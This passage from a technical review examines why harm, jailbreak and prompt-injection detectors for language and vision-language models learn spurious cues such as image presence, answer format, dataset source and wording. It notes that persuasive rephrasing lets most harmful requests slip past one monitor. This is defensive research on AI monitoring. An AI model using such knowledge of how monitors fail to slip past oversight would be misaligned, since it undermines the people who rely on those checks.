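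They also trained linear probes to distinguish harmless prompts, refused harmful prompts and answered harmful prompts. The probes were almost perfect in the middle and deep layers. Image presence can't explain this accuracy, because all the inputs had images. The probes could have detected either harmfulness or something correlated with it, such as source or topic. If they detected harmfulness, then a probe trained on a mixture of text and images has a strong cue available besides image presence.

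### A near-perfect score that may reflect the source

A detector's score is hard to interpret when the benign and harmful test inputs come from different datasets, as they did in the original test of JailDAM, the anomaly detector that learns only from benign inputs. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* repeated that test with much simpler methods. The training data were 414 benign examples from MM-Vet-v2, a benchmark of general questions about images. The test data were the remaining fifth of MM-Vet-v2, used as benign inputs, and attacks from three other datasets.

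One of the simple methods takes the hidden state z from a middle layer of LLaVA and computes its Mahalanobis distance from the benign training examples:

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here μ is the average of the benign states, and Σ is their covariance, which describes how much they vary in each direction. The formula measures distance relative to this variation. If benign states have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a move of 1 counts as 0.5 in the first and 10 in the second. The detector flags inputs whose states are far from μ by this measure.

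This method reached an AUROC of 0.9936, compared with 0.9550 for JailDAM. It was fitted without any attack examples, and nothing in its formula refers to harm. But every benign example in this test came from MM-Vet-v2 and every attack came from somewhere else, so a detector could separate them just by recognizing MM-Vet-v2. Mahalanobis distance is well suited to that, because it gives the most weight to features that hardly vary within the benign dataset.

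The same distance computed on vectors from FLAVA, a general image-and-text encoder outside the protected model, still gave 0.977. On the paper's harder benchmark, which mixes sources within each class, the best classifiers on FLAVA vectors got only about 0.6. The two tests used different classifiers, so the comparison isn't exact, but such a large drop also suggests that the original test was easy for reasons other than harm.

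None of this is evidence that the detector used image presence as a cue. The benign inputs and the attacks in the original test both had images, so the presence of an image could hardly have helped the detector tell them apart.

Image presence also can't explain JailDAM's failure on medical images. JailDAM flags inputs by their reconstruction error, which averaged 0.099 on familiar benign inputs, 0.158 on attacks and 0.166 on harmless questions about medical images. The medical questions therefore scored as slightly more suspicious than the attacks. The familiar inputs had images too, so something else, such as subject or source, must have raised the error on the medical questions.

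The expanded test also included harmless text-only instructions from the Alpaca dataset, which had lower errors than the medical questions. This is consistent with an image raising the score. But Alpaca also differs from the medical set in subject, length and wording, and the paper's explanation is that its instructions are simpler. Isolating the effect of image presence would require testing the same instructions with and without a blank image.

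### Scoring against both classes

The paper's remedy is to measure distance from known attacks as well as from known benign inputs. Its Mahalanobis version models each training dataset as a separate cluster and computes

score = (distance to nearest benign dataset) − (distance to nearest malicious dataset)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a medical question is 9 units from the nearest benign dataset and 14 from the nearest malicious one. A detector that flags anything more than 6 units from benign data would flag it. The contrastive score is 9 − 14 = −5, so the question passes because it is even farther from the malicious data than from the benign data. A second version of the score uses the distances to the 50th-nearest benign and 50th-nearest malicious examples instead of the distances to clusters.

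Applying the idea to JailDAM itself means training a second network to reconstruct attacks and subtracting its reconstruction error from the first network's. This raised JailDAM's AUROC on the harder benchmark from 0.789 to 0.915.

That benchmark puts text-only and image inputs in both classes, but in different proportions:

| | Benign inputs with an image | Malicious inputs with an image |
|---|---|---|
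| Training | 218 of 1,000 | 550 of 1,000 |
| Testing | 450 of 1,000 | 350 of 900 |

In the training set, 72% of the inputs with images are malicious, compared with 37% of those without. Image presence is thus a spurious cue as defined earlier. In the test set, inputs with images are slightly less likely to be malicious than those without. A detector that flagged every input with an image and no others would be right for 67% of the training examples and 47% of the test examples.

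On LLaVA, the Mahalanobis version reached an average AUROC of 0.986 on the test set, and the nearest-neighbour version reached 0.977. Scores that high rule out image presence as the main cue for either detector, but it could still have some influence. At the paper's chosen thresholds, the Mahalanobis version flagged 15% of benign inputs and the nearest-neighbour version flagged 10%. The benign images in the test all came from VizWiz, a collection of questions that blind people asked about photos. If all of the Mahalanobis version's false positives were on VizWiz, it would be flagging a third of those photos and no benign text. The paper gives only an overall rate for each version, which doesn't show how the false positives were split between images and text.

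The method also deliberately uses dataset source. A small network compresses the hidden state from 4,096 numbers to 256 before the method measures any distances. One term in the network's training objective pulls examples from the same dataset together and pushes different datasets apart, and another separates benign from malicious examples. Removing the dataset term lowered the Mahalanobis version's AUROC on LLaVA from 0.988 to 0.924 in a separate set of runs. Most of the test datasets do not appear in training, so the detector can't label their examples just by identifying the dataset, but it still classifies a new input by which known dataset it most resembles.

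This becomes a weakness when an attack resembles none of the malicious datasets. When training included no conversations that begin harmlessly and become malicious over several turns, both versions failed to detect them. Adding five to ten examples dramatically improved detection.

The detector's performance also depends on which tokens it uses. When the researchers averaged the hidden states of all tokens instead of using only the last one, the nearest-neighbour version's AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.727. They attribute this to irrelevant tokens obscuring the safety signal. Averaging could also make image presence more prominent. In a prompt with 500 image tokens and 20 text tokens, for example, 96% of the averaged tokens come from the image.

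A detector can also fail on harmless photos without having learned any cue. JailGuard, one of the methods in the comparison, alters the input in several ways, such as rotating the picture, and flags it if the model's answers disagree. Rotation changed the model's answers on VizWiz photos, which JailGuard counted as a sign of attack. In one case, the model read a blurry string of letters differently each time. Adding harmless photos to a training set would not fix this problem, because JailGuard's rule isn't learned from training data.

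### When the text already gives away the harm

A detector may score well on image-based attacks without using the image. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, found that in many safety benchmarks the text repeats what is dangerous in the image, a problem they call visual safety information leakage. One example pairs a gambling scene with a request for instructions on setting up an online gambling site. They define an unsafe image-text pair as having leakage if a safety judge also calls it unsafe from the text alone.

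To measure it, they ran a guard model, Llama Guard 3 Vision, on four datasets:

| Dataset | Unsafe with image and text | Also unsafe from text alone |
|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 54.80% | 54.40% |
| JailbreakV | 65.36% | 65.00% |
| HarmBench (image version) | 30.91% | 30.00% |
| VLSafe | 91.35% | 91.08% |

In every dataset, fewer than 1% of the pairs needed the image for the guard to flag them as unsafe. But a guard that ignored images would give the same results with and without them, so this could mean either that the text reveals the harm or that the guard barely uses the images. The guard flagged less than a third of the HarmBench pairs, so it may have missed some harmful images.

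Hu and colleagues ran a second experiment that doesn't depend on how well the guard reads images. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B for safety on text alone, and the share of safe answers rose from 51% to 96% on FigStep and from 25% to over 99% on VLSafe. Fine-tuning on image–text pairs gave 99% on FigStep and 96% on VLSafe. If text-only training works about as well, the text must carry most of what the model needs to refuse.

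VLSBench is a set of about 2,400 image–text pairs built without this leakage. GPT-4o rewrote harmful questions so that the picture showed the danger and the text no longer revealed it. The model tuned on text gave safe answers to only 14% of the pairs, compared with 21% and 27% for two versions tuned on image–text pairs and 21% for GPT-4o.

Li and colleagues' neuron experiments are consistent with this. Using text, they found 48 to 130 neurons per model that cause refusals. Disabling these neurons cut refusals of harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average, while disabling the neurons found with images cut them by about one point. Disabling the text neurons cut refusals by 20 points even when the instruction was neutral and only the picture was harmful.

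Leakage weakens the case that detectors score high on image-based attacks because they respond to the presence of an image. They may instead be responding to harmful text, which is a legitimate reason to flag those requests, and a detector that does this would let the holiday photo through. But a high score on these attacks is not evidence that a detector can interpret images.

Image presence is still a cue after the leakage is removed. Every pair in VLSBench has an image and is unsafe, so a detector that flagged every image would catch them all. If a developer trained a detector on these pairs and used ordinary text-only chat as the benign class, the text would look harmless in both classes, and image presence would separate the classes perfectly.

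## Output format as a cue

A guard model can detect the output format, such as one option letter or free text, from the user's instructions. A probe can detect it from the hidden state at the last prompt token, which the model uses to produce the first token of its answer. "Reply with one letter" and "write a guide" call for different first tokens, so this hidden state differs between them.

### How a probe can read an answer that doesn't exist yet

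At the last layer, a language model gives each token v in its vocabulary a score u_v · h. Here h is the hidden state after a final rescaling, and u_v is a learned vector for that token. The model turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. The total cancels when two tokens are compared, for example "B" and "To":

ln(P(B) / P(To)) = (u_B − u_To) · h

Suppose a quiz question makes the model 1,000 times as likely to begin with "B" as with "To", and a request for a guide does the reverse. The right-hand side is then about 6.9 for the quiz and −6.9 for the guide. Since it is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, a linear probe with the weights u_B − u_To could compute it and would separate the two requests perfectly.

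This derivation applies only to the last layer at the position just before the answer. In a chat model, the same marker follows the user's final word whatever answer the user wants, so the derivation doesn't apply to a probe at that word. It also doesn't apply to the many probes that read a middle layer.

Experiments suggest that a model's middle layers carry information about an answer's length before the model has written it. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained small networks on the hidden states of prompts to predict features of answers the model had not started to write. They predicted the answer's length, the number of steps in a mathematical solution and, for prompts that asked for an explanation first, the option the model would eventually choose. The predictions beat the baselines in instruction-tuned Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, including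 on prompts from new datasets, where they were less accurate. The middle layers gave the best predictions of length. *LARFT* (2026) also finds that the final length becomes readable around layer 10, though it measures this at the first token of the answer instead of the last token of the prompt.

Dong and colleagues trained networks with a hidden layer, so their results don't show that a linear probe could do as well. A hidden state could also contain the answer's form without a harm detector using it.

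### Requested answer, layout and subject

The form of the answer is easy to confuse with the layout of the prompt. "Is Canberra the capital of Australia? Yes or no" is an ordinary sentence, but the requested answer is one word. A question with four lettered options is laid out like a quiz, but the answer should be long if the user adds "explain your reasoning first". The subject is separate from both, since a user can ask about algebra or explosives in either layout and request either kind of answer.

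Benchmarks usually combine a particular subject, question layout and answer format. MMLU, a large set of exam questions, has academic subjects, a multiple-choice layout and one-letter answers. If a detector treats MMLU differently from ordinary chat, any of these features could be the reason.

The clearest evidence that a probe can respond to format comes from research on evaluation awareness, which asks whether a model can tell a test from real use. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained linear probes on the last token's hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The test questions came from the MMLU, ARC and GSM8K benchmarks, and the real requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of user chats. Devbunova matched the two groups for length. Another language model then rewrote some of the real requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

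The probe classified 94.5% of the requests as test questions when they were rewritten with a rigid structure, compared with none of the originals. Rewriting them in academic prose without that structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to structure rather than tone.

The rewriting changed both the layout and the requested answer, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. Some rewrites accidentally contained answer content, such as a filled-in "Answer:" field, and before Devbunova removed it, the probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as test questions. This hints that the requested answer mattered. A quiz with its answer filled in still looks like a quiz but no longer requires a letter as the answer, which would lower the score if the probe partly detects the upcoming answer. However, the leaked text also changed the prompt's wording and ending, and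 Devbunova concludes only that it suppressed the format signal.

An earlier paper, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), tried to rule out spurious cues by comparing its probe with two baselines. It reports an AUROC of 0.816 for the probe, 0.584 for a classifier that used prompt length, and 0.598 for one that counted special characters, and concludes that the probe had learned meaningful features. But neither baseline measures whether a prompt has four options or asks for a letter as the answer, so the comparison doesn't test the most obvious cue, the multiple-choice format.

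Devbunova also trained a probe on data with structured and free-form prompts in both classes. It misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and recognized all the conversational test prompts, every one of which the original probe had missed. But the new probe may have learned dataset source instead of format, because all the real requests, rewritten or not, came from ShareGPT and all the test prompts came from other datasets. The held-out examples came from the same sources as the training examples, so they can't rule this out. Li and colleagues' search for refusal neurons similarly picked up dataset source when image presence was constant.

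These probes were not harm detectors, but both classified every prompt from HarmBench and a similar set, AdvBench, as real use. Harmful requests therefore fell in the same class as ordinary chat, while quizzes fell in the other. A harm detector trained on such requests, with exam questions as the benign class, could easily separate the two classes without measuring harm.

### Three possible errors

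Suppose that asking for a single letter adds a vector d to the hidden state, so that it adds w · d to the probe's sum. Suppose also that, without this addition, a benign question gives a sum of −2 and a harmful one a sum of 2, and that the probe flags anything above 0. What happens to quizzes then depends on where single-letter answers occurred in training:

| Single-letter answers in training | Example of w · d | Benign quiz | Harmful quiz |
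|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly in harmful examples | 3 | 1, flagged | 5, flagged |
| Mostly in benign examples | −3 | −5, passes | −1, passes |
| In no examples | Positive, negative or near 0 | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |

If a developer takes harmful examples from a multiple-choice exam on weapons chemistry and benign ones from chat logs, the detector could learn to flag the multiple-choice format. It would then flag a geography quiz. Users would complain, and a test on any benign quiz would reveal the problem.

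In the middle row, a developer takes benign examples from MMLU and harmful ones from a list of free-text requests, so the detector can learn to treat a quiz format as a sign that a prompt is benign. This error is harder to notice because developers often check for false positives on benign benchmarks, many of which ask for short answers, and there the cue lowers the false positive rate. Exposing the error requires harmful questions in quiz format, which most of the tests described below lack.

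In the bottom row, the training data say nothing about quizzes, but the probe still gives them a score. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights ends up with

w = C × Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) hᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a benign one, pᵢ is the probe's score for that example, hᵢ is its hidden state and C is a constant set by the strength of the penalty. Harmful examples therefore enter the sum with positive weights and benign ones with negative weights, and because the probe also has a constant b, the two sets of weights balance. The sign of w · d depends on which group's states lie further along d on average, with more weight on the examples that the probe gets most wrong. If the harmful prompts happened to be terse commands that made short answers slightly more likely, the probe would push every quiz towards "harmful". With a different set of harmful prompts,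 it could do the opposite.

Anomaly detectors are more predictable in this case, since a format missing from their training data should raise the score.

### AutoSteer's near-perfect separation

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe AutoSteer, which changes a model's output layer to make a refusal more likely when a probe's score exceeds 0.5. The probe is a network with one hidden layer of 64 units. Wu and colleagues trained it on 3,000 toxic examples from VLSafe, a dataset of harmful requests paired with images, and 3,000 safe examples they constructed.

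To choose which layer to read, AutoSteer subtracts the hidden state of a safe sentence from that of a similarly worded toxic one. It does this for many pairs and picks the layer where the differences point most consistently in the same direction. For the vision-language model LLaVA-OV, this was layer 20.

Wu and colleagues then tested probes at several layers on toxic inputs from VLSafe and another dataset, ToViLaG+. Their only benign test set was RealWorldQA, which asks questions about everyday photos. On LLaVA-OV, the probes at most layers were more than 98% accurate. In an appendix on grading this model's answers, they describe the correct answers for RealWorldQA and MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions they used to check general ability, as typically a single letter, yes or no, or a simple number.

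Toxicity and answer format may therefore have been correlated in the test. Wu and colleagues did not examine this possibility, so the following interpretation of the accuracy is an inference. If the toxic test inputs asked for free text, a detector could have separated the two classes by flagging every request for more than a few characters of output. The high accuracy does not show that the probe would pass a harmless request to describe a photo at length, or catch a dangerous multiple-choice question.

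It does show that the probe does not flag photo questions with short answers, so neither an attached image nor a request for a short answer is enough to trigger it. This is evidence that the probe does not make the error in the top row of the table.

The training set also makes a pure format rule unlikely. Wu and colleagues made safe examples by converting VLSafe prompts into harmless ones. If the converted prompts still asked for the same kind of answer, format could not have separated the training classes, and the probes must have reached their high training accuracy by learning something else, such as toxic wording. Short answers would then be missing from both classes, as in the bottom row, but they could still have lowered the scores on RealWorldQA by accident. In that case, the benign test would make the probe look more reliable than it is on longer requests.

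Probes at layers 4 and 8 of LLaVA-OV did well when the text was toxic but failed when only the image was toxic. Only the probes at layers 16 and 20 generalized well to toxic images. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the early layers rely on shallow correlations. If the inputs where only the image was toxic asked for free text, the shallow correlation was probably not output format, since a probe that flagged every free-text request would have caught them, and toxic words are a better explanation. In a second model, Chameleon, probes failed on toxic images at every layer.

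AutoSteer's unchanged accuracy on both benign benchmarks is weak evidence for Wu and colleagues' claim that it acts only when needed, because steering hardly affected these benchmarks even when it was always on. Constant steering lowered LLaVA-OV's accuracy by one percentage point on RealWorldQA and 0.6 points on MMMU, or five and three questions out of 500. If AutoSteer wrongly intervened on a fifth of the questions, we would expect it to lose only about one question on each benchmark. The probe's own accuracy on RealWorldQA is a much better measure of whether it stayed below its threshold.

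### Asking for the same answer every time

If the requested answer affects the last token's state, a developer could try requesting the same form of answer for every input. *Prompted to Discriminate* tests a method that does this, although its purpose was to improve detection on unfamiliar datasets. David and Fomin append an instruction to the prompt that tells the model to begin its response with "Input is", followed by a class. One version names the classes malicious and benign, while another calls them A and B without explaining the letters. After the probe reads the hidden state, the system removes the instruction so that the user gets the normal answer.

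David and Fomin compared these suffixes with two that don't ask for a classification. One states an unrelated fact about the ocean, and the other tells the model to read the message carefully and answer completely. They tested each suffix on nine datasets containing malicious prompts, each time leaving the tested dataset out of training. The table gives the average change relative to using no suffix, in percentage points. Detection is the share of malicious prompts caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

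| Suffix | AUROC: Llama | AUROC: Qwen | AUROC: Gemma | Detection: Llama | Detection: Qwen | Detection: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 | – | – | – |
| Read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 | −9.1 | +4.7 | +17.3 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 | −8.4 | +4.2 | +17.6 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 | +19.6 | +4.5 | +24.2 |

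The meaningless labels improved AUROC about as much as the real ones. On Llama and Gemma, the difference was small enough to pass a statistical test of equivalence. David and Fomin conclude that asking the model to classify produces the gain in ranking, regardless of the criterion.

One possible explanation is that a classification suffix removes variation in the expected output format. Without it, the last token's state reflects the model preparing an essay for one prompt and a single word for another, and these differences vary between datasets. The suffix makes the model always prepare the same kind of answer. The Llama results fit this explanation, because the two suffixes that left the user's request in force didn't help. The Gemma results fit less well, since even the fact about the ocean raised AUROC. The explanation remains a conjecture because David and Fomin did not vary the answer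 format of the inputs or test heavily formatted prompts such as tables and code.

Their own measurements suggest a broader effect. For each source of attacks, they computed the direction from the average benign state to the average malicious one. In Gemma, the average cosine between these directions was 0.18 (nearly perpendicular) without a suffix and 0.90 with a classification suffix. The suffix therefore made different kinds of attack more alike for a linear probe, which could happen whether or not the influence of output format changed.

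A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many attacks at a low false positive rate. On Llama, the A/B suffix improved AUROC but reduced the share of attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate. For AdvBench, that share fell from 78% to 37%, whereas naming the real classes raised it to 94%.

### False positives on structured tool outputs

Layout can cause errors even when the input doesn't request an answer. An AI agent calls tools, such as a calendar or a customer database, and reads what they return. An attacker can plant instructions in those outputs (prompt injection), so some developers screen every output with a detector. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen of these detectors. To get outputs that were certain to be benign, Liu ran the correct tool calls for the tasks in two agent benchmarks, without any attacks. AgentDojo returns YAML, a format of labelled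 fields, and τ-bench returns JSON, which is similar but uses more punctuation.

ProtectAI v2, a popular detector, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages, 30.1% of AgentDojo's outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. An agent that stopped whenever the detector flagged an output would have failed to finish 80% of the τ-bench tasks. Another detector, PIGuard, gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a record containing only the message "Password updated."

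| Detector | Ordinary text flagged | AgentDojo outputs flagged | τ-bench outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.3% | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 66.9% |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 1.6% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

None of the documentation for these five detectors reports training on agent inputs. Their results illustrate how hard it is to predict what a detector will do with an unfamiliar format. Even the two sizes of ProtectAI v2 differ by a factor of almost 50 on τ-bench, and Prompt Guard 2 hardly ever flags a benign output. Still, across all fifteen detectors, those with high false positive rates on one agent benchmark also tended to have high rates on the other.

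Tool outputs differ from web pages in subject and wording as well as layout. Liu came closer to isolating layout by removing the field names from AgentDojo's YAML and leaving only the values. PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it still caught about three quarters of the injections. Removing the field names also changed some of the wording, so the effect may not be due to layout alone.

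In another comparison, Liu kept the text the same and changed only the label for the input's source, which a detector called Sheltron takes along with the text. Changing that label from "other" to "tool_result" reduced Sheltron's false positive rate on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%. But neither change made an unsuitable detector good. Without the field names, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's injections when Liu set its threshold for a false positive rate of 1%.

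These detectors detect planted instructions rather than harmful requests, and they classify text directly instead of reading another model's hidden states. Their results are good evidence that layout can cause false positives, but they give no evidence of how a harm probe responds to the kind of answer a user requests.

### Quizzes and mathematics in harm detectors

Results from an actual harm detector count against the simplest version of the worry that such detectors learn output format instead of harmfulness. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026), a workshop paper, describes HERALD, which measures at every layer how closely the last token's hidden state aligns with a direction that separates harmful from safe training prompts. A small network then classifies the prompt from how this alignment changes through the layers, including how steadily it rises and where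 it first becomes strong.

Mohammad and Bayazıt trained the last-token detector HERALD on WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and benign prompts, and ran it on benign benchmarks with four language models. Its true negative rate, the share of benign prompts it passed, was at least 99.4% on MMLU for every model and 100% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Evidently, a detector can read the last token and still pass thousands of quiz questions with few mistakes.

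HERALD did worse on Alpaca, a set of general free-form instructions, where it passed between 93.9% and 97.1% of prompts. Short answers lowering the harm score would explain this, but subject matter could equally explain it, since a general instruction can sound more like a harmful request than an algebra question does. Harmful multiple-choice questions would help separate these explanations, but Mohammad and Bayazıt tested only benign prompts on these benchmarks. Their result is strong evidence against the top row of the earlier table but doesn't rule out the middle one.

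Other detectors do react to mathematics. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared three gates, which are detectors that decide whether to steer a model towards refusal. One gate came from an earlier method, CAST, whose search procedure chose a classifier at layer 13 with a threshold of 0.25 for Llama-3.1. This gate triggered on many harmless questions from two maths datasets, GSM8K and the harder MATH500.

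Output format or topic might explain this, because the problems in both sets all have a definite mathematical answer and are all about mathematics. Separating the two explanations would require tests that vary only the format, such as posing the same question about fractions twice, asking for an essay one time and a number the other.

The threshold could also be at fault. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a harm probe threshold set on one dataset does not transfer to another. Kwon and colleagues did not use their mathematical problems to construct the gates. If these problems raise all scores for any reason, a fixed threshold will produce false positives even when the gate still ranks harmful prompts higher.

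Kwon and colleagues' own gate had a more consistent boundary. It uses a direction from harmful prompts the model answered to harmful prompts it refused. If the prompts in both groups asked for free text, output format would largely cancel out of that direction, as image presence did in Wei and colleagues' construction. The gate also averages over all layers, so the choice of prompts may not be why it did better.

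The HERALD and CAST results both include GSM8K and Llama-3.1. HERALD flagged none of the math problems as harmful, while CAST's scores for many of them crossed its threshold. A detector can therefore read the model's hidden states without confusing mathematics with harm. Whether it confuses them depends on the directions it learns, the layers it reads and the threshold its developer chooses.

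## Wording as a cue

Wording is the easiest cue to isolate because an experimenter can replace one word in a prompt and leave the rest unchanged. Adding an image or requesting a different output format tends to change several things at once, so the best-controlled evidence that harm detectors learn superficial features comes from text.

### How far word counts go

The most thorough of these studies is by Wang and colleagues, who published the final version in July 2026. They trained each probe on one malicious dataset and one benign dataset. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two datasets.

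They then gave the same task to naive Bayes, a classifier that never sees a hidden state. It treats the words of a prompt as independent pieces of evidence and adds them up:

log-odds = ln(P(harmful) / P(benign)) + Σ ln(P(word | harmful) / P(word | benign))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two classes are equally common and that harmful prompts contain "bomb" 40 times as often as benign ones and "bath" a fifth as often. If no other word favours either class, "How do I make a bath bomb?" gets a log-odds score of 3.7 − 1.6 = 2.1, which is an 89% probability of harm.

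A naive Bayes classifier that counted single words and pairs of neighbouring words was between 84% and 100% accurate, and above 95% for most pairs of datasets. Vocabulary alone is nearly enough to separate these datasets, so a probe's high score on them is not evidence that it detects harm. But the comparison doesn't show that the probe uses vocabulary, because two classifiers can agree on every prompt for different reasons.

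Tests on unfamiliar datasets gave the first sign that the probes had learned something other than harm. Probes on seven language models, trained with Alpaca as the benign class and either of two malicious datasets as the harmful class, detected at most 31% of HarmBench and 43% of AdvBench. One probe detected nothing in HarmBench. The probes did better on Dolly, an unfamiliar set of benign instructions, and correctly classified 79% to 95% of it as benign. The features they had learned to associate with harm were mostly missing from the new harmful prompts.

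### Harmless prompts with harmful phrasing

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in malicious prompts with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes on the original prompts and tested them on the altered ones.

For Gemma-3-4b-it, with Alpaca as the benign class, the probe's accuracy on the JailbreakBench dataset fell from 98.6% to 8.0% after cleaning removed the harm from the prompts. The correct label for the cleaned prompts is "benign", so an accuracy of 8.0% means that the probe still flagged 92% of them as harmful.

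The 8.0% is the share of cleaned prompts that the probe called benign, so it flagged the other 92%. The paper's later analysis counts "benign" as the correct label for these prompts, and its conclusions make sense only with that scoring. However, one table caption better fits the opposite reading, in which "malicious" is still the correct label and the probe let through almost all the harmless prompts, as a good detector should. Across all 24 combinations of model and datasets, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the cleaned prompts.

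Some of these errors may be due to overfitting. Accuracy on cleaned HarmBench is always a multiple of 0.5 percentage points, as it would be for 200 prompts. A held-out fifth of those would be only 40 prompts, and accuracy would move in steps of 2.5 points. Unless the published figures are averages over several runs, the test therefore included cleaned versions of training prompts. A probe that had memorized the bomb question as harmful could flag the bread question just because their hidden states are close together.

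The instructions to GPT-4o for cleaning the prompts also give "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money", so some of the cleaned prompts are probably nonsense.

In a further test, GPT-4o reworded the cleaned prompts without changing their meaning. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that the probes flagged, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | AdvBench, cleaned | AdvBench, cleaned and reworded | HarmBench, cleaned | HarmBench, cleaned and reworded |
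|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | 75.6% | 17.3% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79.4% | 4.0% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 73.6% | 0.2% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

This is the paper's most convincing result. Both versions of each prompt are harmless and ask for the same thing, so the difference must come from how GPT-4o phrased them. Wang and colleagues call the feature an instructional pattern.

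The result doesn't rule out that the probes responded partly to meaning. They had let through most harmful prompts from unfamiliar datasets, so they may pass anything phrased in an unfamiliar way. Rewording the original harmful prompts would have tested this. If a probe still flagged the reworded harmful prompts but passed the reworded harmless ones, it would be responding to meaning as well as phrasing.

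A prompt's wording is also correlated with its output format. "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a bread" both call for a set of steps, so a probe that had learned to flag requests for instructions would make the same mistakes on cleaned prompts. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to keep the reworded prompts instructional, which suggests that format doesn't fully explain the results. But they did not measure whether rewording changed the answer the model was about to give, so their experiments are consistent with a format cue but do not isolate one.

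These results are weaker evidence about images, because all of the prompts were plain text. The probes used an easy cue even though other information was available, which makes it more plausible that a probe would use image presence if its training set allowed it. The results don't show how strongly an image would move the score, because that depends on how far the image shifts the hidden state.

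### Is the limit in the model or the probe?

The failure did not depend much on the probe's design. Logistic regression and a small neural network matched the original classifier's 99.0% accuracy on familiar data but fell to between 23% and 30% on cleaned data. Probing a different layer didn't help either. Probes at the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, were already 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data, which also suggests that the datasets differ in something shallow.

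Wang and colleagues also asked three of the language models to answer yes or no to whether each prompt was malicious. Accuracy was at least 96.5% on two malicious and two benign datasets. They conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes don't use that understanding. This might help explain why classification suffixes such as David and Fomin's improve a probe's ranking.

The conclusion is slightly too strong, because the published comparison used the ordinary datasets, which naive Bayes can nearly separate by counting words. It didn't include the cleaned prompts, where a model that recognizes harm would have to classify the bread question as harmless.

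### Alarming words in innocent questions

XSTest is a set of prompts for finding systems that refuse too much. Its safe prompts use alarming words innocently, as in "How to kill a Python process". Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of these safe prompts. Unlike the cleaned prompts, these are natural questions that people wrote, and the probes had not trained on close variants of them, so memorization is a poor explanation for the result.

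A partial replication from October 2026 supports the finding but also shows that it depends on the training set. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* trained its probes on XSTest itself, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The unsafe counterpart of the Python question is "How can I kill a person?" Because the alarming words occur in both classes, they do little to distinguish them.

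Each test held out one type of safe prompt together with its unsafe counterparts. Across four base models, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.878 to 0.931. The best text-only classifier, which used counts of short character sequences, reached 0.728. The hidden states therefore contain information about harm beyond the vocabulary, and a probe can learn to use it when vocabulary doesn't identify the harmful prompts.

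That advantage shrank on OR-Bench, an independent benchmark containing prompts that its moderation process judged toxic and others that sound harmful but that it judged safe. The probes' AUROC fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that only sounded harmful. They flagged no more than 3% of Alpaca's everyday instructions, so a developer who measured false positives only on Alpaca would have missed the problem. The OR-Bench labels may contain errors, since a moderation system can mistake a harmful prompt for a safe one.

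*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) studies streaming probes, which score a conversation as the model processes it, and finds that they frequently misclassify benign prompts containing sensitive biological terms. Specialists who use such terms are likely to encounter this error often. The paper proposes a probe that requires evidence from several parts of the text, rather than a single term, before it flags harm.

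The same paper reports evidence against a simple keyword explanation. Probes trained on a base model reached an AUROC of up to 0.9885 on versions of the model fine-tuned with character-level ciphers, which disguise the spelling of words, so the probes can't have been matching the literal text. They could still have been responding to the concept behind a single word, which the model might represent similarly however the word is spelled.

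Phrasing can lower a score as well as raise it. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) found that rewording requests lowered a monitor's AUROC by at most 0.03. But of the requests the monitor flagged in plain form, it flagged only 11% when they were framed persuasively. The two findings are compatible if the new phrasing lowers the scores of harmful and benign requests by similar amounts, just as a photo might raise every score by a constant. The order of the scores, which determines AUROC, then stays the same while most of the harmful requests drop below the threshold.

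Llorente-Saguer (2026) is more optimistic about probes. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports that harmful intent is linearly separable in 12 models, using a direction fitted to 100 labelled examples per class. But separability alone doesn't show that a probe detects harmfulness rather than wording. Wang and colleagues' probes also separated harmful from benign prompts almost perfectly until the phrasing changed.

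### An AUROC far below chance

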